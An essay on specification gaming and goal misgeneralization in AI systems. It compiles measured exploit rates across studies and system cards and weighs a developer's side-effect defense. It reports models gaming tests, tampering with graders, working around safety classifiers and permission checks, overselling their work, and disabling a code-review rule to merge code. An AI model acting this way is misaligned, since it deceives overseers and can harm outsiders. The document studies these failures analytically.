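# Known rates of specification gaming and the limits of a designer's side-effect defense

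## Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and the claim that a harm was a side effect

Specification gaming, which many sources call reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the stated objective without doing what the people who set the objective wanted. Developers train AI systems against some measure of success, such as points in a game or the number of tests a piece of software passes, and that measure can rise for reasons that have little to do with success. Most of the early examples were harmless, but some recent ones were not. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

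When such behaviour hurts someone, the developer can say that it never wanted the harm, which was a side effect of building something useful. Moral philosophy and criminal law both give this claim some weight. How much it deserves in a given case depends on how the behaviour comes about and how well the developer could have foreseen it.

### Gaming a score

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known case appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The company's researchers used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely.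 Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the trained program steered the boat in a wide circle in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

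The points here were the specified objective, meaning the reward, score or instruction that the developer wrote down or built. For a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software on its own, the specified objective is often a set of tests that a program must pass. SWE-bench Pro, a common benchmark for such agents, consists of old bugs from real software projects, so their repairs are already public. Jain reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known repair, instead of working one out, in 63 percent of its successful runs. Usually it found the repair on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. Less often it found the repair in the project's own stored history, which extended past the date of the bug. Jain's employer, the coding-tool company Cursor, sells a competing model, but it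 reported that blocking both routes lowered its own model's score more than Opus's.

Looking up a repair counts as gaming here because the test was supposed to measure whether the agent can solve the bug itself. A working programmer who looked one up would be saving everyone time, and Jain grants that some tests are meant to reward good use of the environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also defines gaming partly by intent. An action games the specification if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, instead uses the term "cheating", which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Under that definition, searching the open web counts only if the task rules it out.

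### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can look much like specification gaming from outside. A system trained on a correct objective learns a different goal that matches the objective in training but departs from it in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including one in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still got through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the far end.

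The reward was correct, since it was given only for collecting coins. The fault lay in the learned goal. "Goal" here means what the trained system's behaviour tends towards, and doesn't imply that the system has desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when they can view its behaviour as performing some task well, and they do not require the system to represent the goal internally.

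*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what the designer wants (a robot that moves a mug promptly and breaks nothing), what the designer writes down (a formula with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place) and what the robot then does. Shah and colleagues use "specification gaming" for a mismatch between what the designer wants and the formula, and "goal misgeneralization" for a mismatch between the formula and the robot's behaviour. The boat is a case of specification gaming because its designers wrote the wrong formula, while CoinRun is a case of goal misgeneralization because the agent ran to the wall even though the formula was right.

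In practice, it can be hard to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect misgeneralization: if nearly all the training questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" would have earned the same ratings. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't settle the question. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which blurs the line further. On that reading, a coin that never moves during training is a specification error too.

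Whether a failure is called specification gaming or goal misgeneralization makes little difference to blame, because the developer chose both the score and the training levels. The two differ in how easily the developer could have spotted the mistake. Anyone can read a scoring rule and look for loopholes, but a wrong learned goal is usually hard to notice until conditions change.

### Why training produces both

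A developer can seldom specify exactly what it wants, so it specifies a measurable proxy that tends to go along with it. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stands in for working code. Training generates many attempts, scores them, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unless the developer adds a separate check, this process doesn't register how an attempt got its score. If one attempt in a thousand passes the tests by a trick, training reinforces the trick as much as it would a legitimate solution, and the next round contains more of it. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, calls this almost a tautology.

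Rogero retells a harmless 2026 example of this loop from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona and built a scoring model to encourage it. The scoring model happened to rate replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable replies that did not. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their replies to tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

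Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the score has no such flaw. Training can distinguish two goals only if pursuing them earns different rewards somewhere in the training data. In CoinRun, an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the right-hand wall earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour the coin. Which goal emerges then depends on the learning method's biases, which Langosco and colleagues expect to favour goals that are simpler or that supply feedback more often. But when they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the tests.

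The same thing happens without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a system that was trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero classifies this as reward hacking, but if the labels were right, it is closer to goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

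A developer might hope to escape the problem of bad scores by choosing a better proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out mathematically when that is possible. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns points R(s, a) to taking action a in situation s. The value of a policy is the total it can expect to earn, Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later occasions counting for less. Call this value T(π) when the points come from the true reward, and P(π) when they come from the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

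P(π′) > P(π) but T(π′) < T(π).

If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never make things worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot's proxy reward is 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom only, the proxy is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower in true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), even though the owner gets less value from it.

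Even the safe proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. If the robot can act randomly, the two-room proxy can rank a worse robot above a better one. It gives 0.5 to a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, and 0 to a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

This fragility is general. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include an open set (roughly, if there is room to nudge the action probabilities a little in every direction), then an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases where the proxy or the true reward rates every policy the same. Since value is points multiplied by frequencies, each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of frequencies. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true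 reward are the same, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar comparison of directions to prove a wider result that includes this theorem as a special case.

The conditions are about as restrictive as they sound. It does not help to consider only policies that come close to the best score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain open sets. With a finite list of policies the news is better: there is always some proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable, provided, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds in a small correction, that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on a single line. But the developer still has to find that proxy, and training a neural network adjusts probabilities by degrees instead of picking from a short list. (Strictly,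 the policies that a particular network can express need not include an open set, so the theorem may not apply to it directly.)

The theorem shows that reward hacking is possible, but Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They add that their definition may be too strict, since it counts disagreements between the proxy and true rewards that no training run would ever reach. In 2022 they also wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, given some care, a claim that is now hard to reconcile with Jain's figures. Their practical advice to train a policy with a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it, has held up better.

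### The side-effect defense

Suppose that a developer releases an agent, the agent games its objective, and the trick harms somebody outside the company. The side-effect defense holds that the harm was neither the developer's aim nor its means, and so deserves less blame or none. Spelled out, it makes four claims:

1. The developer did not aim at the harm.
2. The harm was not the means by which the developer got what it wanted.
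3. The developer did not foresee the harm, or foresaw it only as a risk.
4. The activity was worth the risk, and the developer carried it out with care.

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to intend that harm. It is the main philosophical support for treating harm intended as an aim or a means differently from harm that is a side effect.

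A developer who says it did not aim at a harm will nearly always be right, almost by definition, because behaviour that the developer wanted would not be specification gaming. For the same reason, calling a behaviour specification gaming proves very little. In the engineering literature "unintended" means unwanted, and a developer can fully expect a behaviour it does not want. But the word is easily taken to mean "unforeseen". Shah and colleagues conflate the two when they describe specification gaming as the case where the specification has a flaw that the designers did not foresee.

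The claim that the harm was not a means to the company's ends usually holds as well. A company that sells coding agents does not need a stranger's server to break, and it would have done just as well if the agent had passed its tests without gaming them. The case is less clear when the company advertises a score inflated by gaming, because it then profits from the gaming, though still not from the damage.

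In criminal law, the claim that a harm was a side effect is usually not a separate defense. Most serious offenses require a state of mind as well as an act, and the prosecution has to prove both. A developer that says it never meant the harm is denying that the prosecution has proved the required state of mind, whereas someone who pleads duress accepts the prosecution's account and offers an excuse. The developer's denial may defeat a charge that requires purpose but be irrelevant to one that requires only recklessness. Arguing that the risk was worth taking is normally also a denial, because it disputes that the risk was unjustifiable. Choosing the lesser of two evils is a separate defense, but an ordinary product release would rarely qualify.

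The side-effect defense is weakest when it claims that nobody foresaw the harm, because specification gaming is an expected result of training against a proxy. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model had a higher exploit rate (the share of test runs in which a system games its specification), with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put coding models in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every one looked for it anyway. Gui attributes this to a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer did leak. Rudner and Toner were already advising policymakers in 2021 to ask what perverse behaviour any proposed system's objective might encourage.

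A developer can no longer say with much credibility that specification gaming as such took it by surprise. It can still say that it foresaw only a risk, without knowing what form the gaming would take or whom it would hurt. That position is respectable, and it is stronger for goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues concede that the theory does not predict whether training will yield the intended goal or another. But the defense then depends on the last claim, that the risk was worth taking and the developer took enough care.

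Rates of specification gaming differ widely between developers. In a tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, exploit rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. One tracker does not settle much about any single model, but a spread this wide makes it hard to argue that training simply produces high rates of gaming, and it raises the question of what the developer at the upper end left undone. That question is harder to answer for goal misgeneralization. Moving 2 percent of the coins was an easy precaution, but only for someone who already knew that the coin's position mattered, and Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before release as a core difficulty.

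## How often systems game their specifications, and what each figure counts

The exploit rates in Gray Swan's tracker range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent across models, but a single model's rate can vary even more across tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and about 30 percent on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it gamed every run. METR offers several possible reasons for the difference between the two collections: on RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

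In one run, METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and switched off a mechanism that the program needed to time the code properly. METR knows of only one such case among its human testers on the same tasks. The testers earned more for higher scores, but they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

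### Tests with room to cheat

Most of the 2026 measurements come from environments that researchers built so that models could cheat and the cheating could be detected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, and in several of them an honest agent cannot get full marks. The data-entry setting gives an agent a few small tasks, one of which is an empty file, and a script that checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. The agent games the specification if it makes up an answer for the empty file and does not mention that the file was empty. Two coding settings, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, include a test that expects a wrong output, so a correct program fails it. In the sales setting, the valid sales fall short of the quarterly quota, and the agent games the specification if it logs invalid sales to reach it.

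Two other settings compare an agent's behaviour under two conditions. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the exploit rate is how much more often it leaves out the link for a hostile customer than for a friendly one. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. The exploit rate is how much more often it hides a message that recommends a rival email assistant than one that recommends a new assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. The last two settings use multiple-choice questions in which a wrong or undesirable answer earns the most points.

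Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed its specifications at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, had the highest rates, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested instead whether agents cheat when they could do the work honestly. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, with 15 minutes per task. The benchmark used fixed rules to check the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the scoring code, skipping required steps and copying answers from files outside the task. One task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this properly takes about eight tool calls, but in one run o3 used only two, because it found a file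 of precomputed identifiers in a neighbouring folder and copied them.

Exploit rates on this benchmark ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat so that detecting it would require much less judgement. They gave twelve models 21 text-based games and a mock file system. Depending on the game, the files let a model cheat by reading the solution, exploiting a bug in the game's source code, reading the opponent's instructions, or writing to a document whose contents went straight into the opponent's prompt. The software recorded any of these actions as a hack.

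Average hack rates ranged from 8.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but rates varied widely between types of cheat. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, yet it exploited the bug 28 percent of the time. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, read the opponent's instructions 60 percent of the time and the hidden solution 10 percent of the time. On average, models exploited bugs nine times as often as they tampered with an opponent's prompt.

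The highest of the 2026 figures comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. The model tried various elaborate ways of stealing the grading material from the testing software. The figure covers one model on one unfinished set of tasks, and it counts efforts to game the tasks whether or not they worked.

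### Real sessions and developers' own figures

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from its own internal work. It looked for "monitor evasion", which means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, and "overselling", which means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. Neither is quite the same as specification gaming, but both can make work look successful when it isn't.

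A language model judged the sessions against a detailed rubric. The researchers had refined the rubric mainly to avoid false alarms about severe cases. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or its consequences were serious. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent. In one severe case, an agent turned off the rule requiring a reviewer to approve its code, merged the code into the main version of the software, and turned the rule back on. The merge set off an automatic deployment.

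Developers also publish figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). On coding problems with no honest solution, Mythos Preview gamed the specification 37.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45 percent of the time. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the rates were 13.3 percent for Mythos Preview and 24 percent for Opus 4.6.

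Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a much smaller figure, from monitoring of the company's internal use. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, very rarely, launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic judged that each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

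OpenAI reports the largest improvement. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised scope 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, but this ratio does not show how often either model was flagged.

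There are also reasons to be cautious about the zero. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the test. If so, the zero would be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it sees no sign of a test.

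| Source | Models and sample | Unit | What counts, and who or what judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2025) | An early version of o3 on two task collections | Run | Exploiting the scoring code or task setup; automatic filters, then human review | 0.7% on HCAST; 100% on one RE-Bench task |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Frontier models in eight settings, plus four before-and-after pairs | Run, or the difference between two rates | High-scoring action that nobody intended; a rule for each setting | Gaming by every frontier model in most settings; 32–170% relative rise after reinforcement learning |
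| Thaman | 13 models, each with 40 task instances and 35 chains of tasks | Step or chain | Six kinds of exploit; fixed rules applied to logs | 0–13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 models in 21 games | Series of three games | Use of a planted cheat; automatic | 8.5–28.5% |
| METR (2026), via Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode | Attempt at a task | Trying to game the task; METR | About 80% |
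| Jain | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | Successful run | Retrieving a known repair; a language model | 63% |
| Transluce | 8,600 real coding sessions | Session | Severe monitor evasion or overselling; a language model | 1.9% and 1.8% |
| Anthropic (April 2026), via *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems | Attempt at a problem | Gaming the problem; Anthropic | 37.5% |
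| Anthropic (September 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 in internal use | Completion | Working around safeguards; Anthropic's monitoring | Under 0.01% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra on difficult or impossible tasks | Share of the time | Going beyond the authorised scope; OpenAI | 0% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%) |

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

An average of the right-hand column would not describe any model or task. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) faced the same problem in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They declined to compute a combined estimate because the benchmarks, threat models and judges differed too much. They treat METR's 2025 cases as examples of what can happen under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common gaming is.

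Much of the variation in these rates comes from differences in the opportunity to cheat. An agent can pass a test that expects a wrong output only by gaming it, whereas each of Thaman's tasks has an honest solution. Many ordinary coding sessions involve no review, so monitor evasion cannot occur in them. Almost half of Transluce's severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions included explicit rules about code review. The 1.9 percent figure therefore combines sessions where evasion was impossible with sessions where it may have been quite likely.

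The figures also depend on how each study defines gaming. METR counted runs in which o3 tried to read answers that were not there, because training had probably instilled the habit, though it acknowledged that it isn't clear whether this is cheating. Roth and colleagues count a model that opens the solution file, even if it would have won anyway. The customer-service measure compares how an agent treats friendly and hostile customers, so an agent that withholds the rating link from everyone has an exploit rate of zero.

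Measured rates also depend on how gaming is detected. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one that looked for abnormally high scores and one that used a language model to read the transcripts. Together they found five real cases, but only two appeared on both lists. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If judges rely on that reasoning, a falling rate could partly reflect gaming that is harder to detect.

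Even with the same behaviour and the same judge, the unit can change a figure enormously. Suppose that an agent has probability p of cheating each time, independently of what it did before. The chance that it cheats at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 10 percent chance of hacking each game, a series of three games contains a hack 27 percent of the time. (Roth and colleagues found that a model that has hacked once will usually do so again, so in practice hacks cluster and the per-game and per-series rates are closer.) A difference in units alone can also produce a gap as large as the one between Anthropic's 0.01 percent and Transluce's 1.9 percent, which is nearly two hundredfold. If a completion is a single response by the model, a long coding session can contain hundreds, and at 0.01 percent each, 200 completions would give a 2 percent chance of at least one incident.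 The two rates are still not equivalent, because Anthropic's figure is only an upper limit and covers different behaviour.

### What a rate of zero means

A test with no observed gaming is easy to over-read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no exploits in Thaman's 40 task instances. If its true exploit rate were p, and the instances were independent, the chance of seeing none in 40 would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

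(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

So a model that cheats on about 7 percent of such tasks would still have a one in twenty chance of completing 40 of them without cheating. As a rule of thumb, if no cases appear in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

Thaman gives a much tighter limit of 1.3 percent by counting every step of a task and every chain of tasks as a separate observation. Forty instances of six steps each, plus 35 chains, make 275 observations, and zero in 275 gives a limit of about 1.3 percent on the two-sided interval that Thaman uses. (The same kind of interval would put the limit for 40 observations at 8.8 percent.) But six steps of the same task, done by the same model, are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real uncertainty lies somewhere between the two calculations.

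Small samples make the higher rates uncertain too. GPT-5.4's 28 percent rate of exploiting bugs comes from 7 out of 25 series of games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 49 percent. Thaman warns against reading much into small differences between models, and the warning applies to most rankings of this kind.

By the 3/n approximation, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without an exploit to rule out an exploit rate above one in a thousand. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports for leading models, those runs would cost $15,000 to $150,000. This would be cheap for a large company, but the result would hold only for the tasks tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an exploit rate of zero on one set of tasks and 1.8 percent on harder versions of them.

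### What raises the rate

The evidence of increased gaming is strongest for reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found relative increases of 32 to 170 percent after such training, so a model that gamed 10 percent of its runs beforehand would game about 13 to 27 percent afterward. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with reinforcement learning. Exploit rates rose by an average of 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This difference is consistent with the models' training, which in every case included coding and mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

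Part of the increase may come from greater competence, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough into the complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. The researchers had no access to the frontier models' training runs, so they cannot say how much of the gaming in their tests carries over from exploits that training rewarded and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that training teaches.

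Thaman found a similar pattern in two DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3's later training relied mostly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 percent and R1-Zero's was 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. Because all of the training after the initial stage differed, Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but does not attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone.

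Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also used V3 as their baseline, but they compared it with a different descendant, DeepSeek-R1, and found a 56 percent increase in gaming. Thaman found a 23-fold difference. Reinforcement learning seems to increase gaming consistently, but the size of the increase varies with the test and the rest of the training, and nobody has a general figure for it.

Task difficulty is the other well-supported influence. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models gamed the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the smallest increases could be chance, but if difficulty made no difference and the models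 were independent, all 13 rates would rise about once in 8,000 tries.

Roth and colleagues found the same pattern in games for most of the models and settings they tried. Hack rates climbed when, for example, they allowed fewer guesses in the word game Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. One explanation is that cheating becomes relatively attractive when the honest route gets longer. Thaman's results on chains of tasks suggest that agents also cheat more when they cannot check their work. Exploit rates jumped when a chain reached five steps, and the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check. Longer chains also offer more chances to cheat, but that alone would not explain why the rates levelled off at six and seven steps.

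The effect of reasoning effort, meaning how much a model writes out before it acts, is weaker. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at different effort levels gamed more on high effort than on low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. A developer could do little with this result, except perhaps stop assuming that more reasoning makes a model less likely to cheat.

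Instructions and tighter test environments can lower gaming rates, in some cases substantially, though in these experiments they seldom reduced every model's rate to zero.

### Whether more capable models game more

Findings conflict on whether more capable models game their specifications more, and Rogero collects several of them. Jain found that more capable models generally gamed more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests a model can pass only by cheating, found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, more capable models gamed less. On METR's suite of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

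Successive models from one company do not steadily improve or worsen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 on OpenAI's measures, despite being more capable. Claude Mythos Preview likewise gamed impossible tasks less than Claude Opus 4.6.

Thaman's results suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how often a model exploits its specification. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but their exploit rates were 0 and 11.8 percent. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won more often without cheating than any other model and still had one of the lowest hack rates.

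The mixed record may be due to two opposing effects of capability. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, but it also finds more tasks easy, and models are less likely to game easy tasks. Which effect is larger will depend on whether a benchmark gives every model the same tasks or gets harder as the models improve. Developers have also trained some models to resist gaming, so gaming rates don't simply rise or fall with capability. Rogero's observation that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways is better supported than any claim about how often they cheat.

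### Goal misgeneralization

Nearly all of these measurements concern specification gaming. Goal misgeneralization has far fewer measured rates, and none of the figures in the table measures it as such. To count cases, a researcher has to know what goal the developer intended, guess what other goal the system might have learned, and build conditions in which the two lead to different behaviour. That was simple in CoinRun, where moving the coin was enough. But nobody has a list of the unintended goals that a language model doing thousands of kinds of work might have learned.

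The closest recent measurement is of o3. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026), in a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave the model beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward, then tested what it did when the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is evidence about a learned goal, but it does not measure the share of ordinary tasks in which that goal would lead the model to act against what its users and developers want.

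Some of the exploit rates may be measuring misgeneralization. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests. If it cheats on them anyway, the likely reason is that cheating was rewarded in training and the habit carried over to tasks that looked similar. The model could be described as having learned a goal of getting high scores, which worked well enough in training but then appeared where nobody wanted it. A benchmark that records only whether an agent cheated cannot distinguish an agent with this learned goal from one that works out a shortcut from scratch each time.

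### What a developer can expect

A developer that trains an agent with reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks should expect it to game some of them, but how often is much harder to predict. The rate could be below 1 percent on routine work and close to 100 percent on a hard task with a visible scoring function, as it was for o3. The developer can't infer where its own agent falls in that range from another company's benchmark result. It would have to test the agent on the work that customers will give it, including some tasks that the agent is likely to fail.

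## From a rate of gaming to a foreseen harm

Suppose that a developer has tested its coding agent on realistic work and found that the agent games 2 percent of its sessions. Suppose also that 1 gamed session in 10,000 seriously harms an outsider, for example by damaging another company's computers. Both figures are invented, although the first is close to Transluce's rate of severe monitor evasion in real sessions. Multiplied together, they give the risk that any one session does serious harm:

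q = 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million.

Few people would object to a single session at those odds. But if customers run a million sessions, the expected number of serious harms is two. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.000002)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.86.

A developer that knew all three numbers could therefore be 86 percent confident that its agent would seriously harm somebody. Whether a court would treat that confidence as knowledge is a separate question. Even leaving that question aside, the 2 percent figure alone is far from enough to show that the developer foresaw this harm.

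### When sessions are not independent

The formula assumes that every session carries the same known risk, independent of the others. But real sessions share a model, and often tools and flaws. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the released model has a flaw that raises the risk to 20 in a million per session, and that otherwise the risk is zero. The average risk is still 2 in a million, and the expected number of harms is still two. But the chance of at least one harm falls to about 10 percent, because harm occurs only if the model has the flaw, in which case there are about 20 harms.

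Milder uncertainty lowers the chance of harm less. If the developer thinks that q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8 in a million, the chance of at least one harm is 58 percent. Uncertainty about a shared risk always lowers this chance because (1 − q)ⁿ is a convex function of q, so averaging it over the possible values of q gives a higher chance of no harm than using the average value does. A developer could therefore fairly say that 86 percent overstates how sure it was, but it would have to add that the expected amount of harm was the same and that the harm would be much greater if q turned out to be high.

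If sessions are independent, a plan to withdraw the agent after the first serious harm cuts the expected number of serious harms from 2 to 0.86 but leaves the chance of at least one at 86 percent.

### From tests to use, and from gaming to harm

The 2 percent rate came from tests, and an agent may behave better or worse in use. Tests with unusual room to cheat would make the rate too high, and an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could make it too low. Customers may also give the agent passwords and permissions that no test included.

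The other number, 1 in 10,000, is much harder to measure. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30,000 gamed sessions without a serious harm to rule out a higher rate. If the agent games 2 percent of sessions, the developer would have to run 1.5 million sessions in total. That is more than the customers in the example will run, so direct testing before release won't establish the rate.

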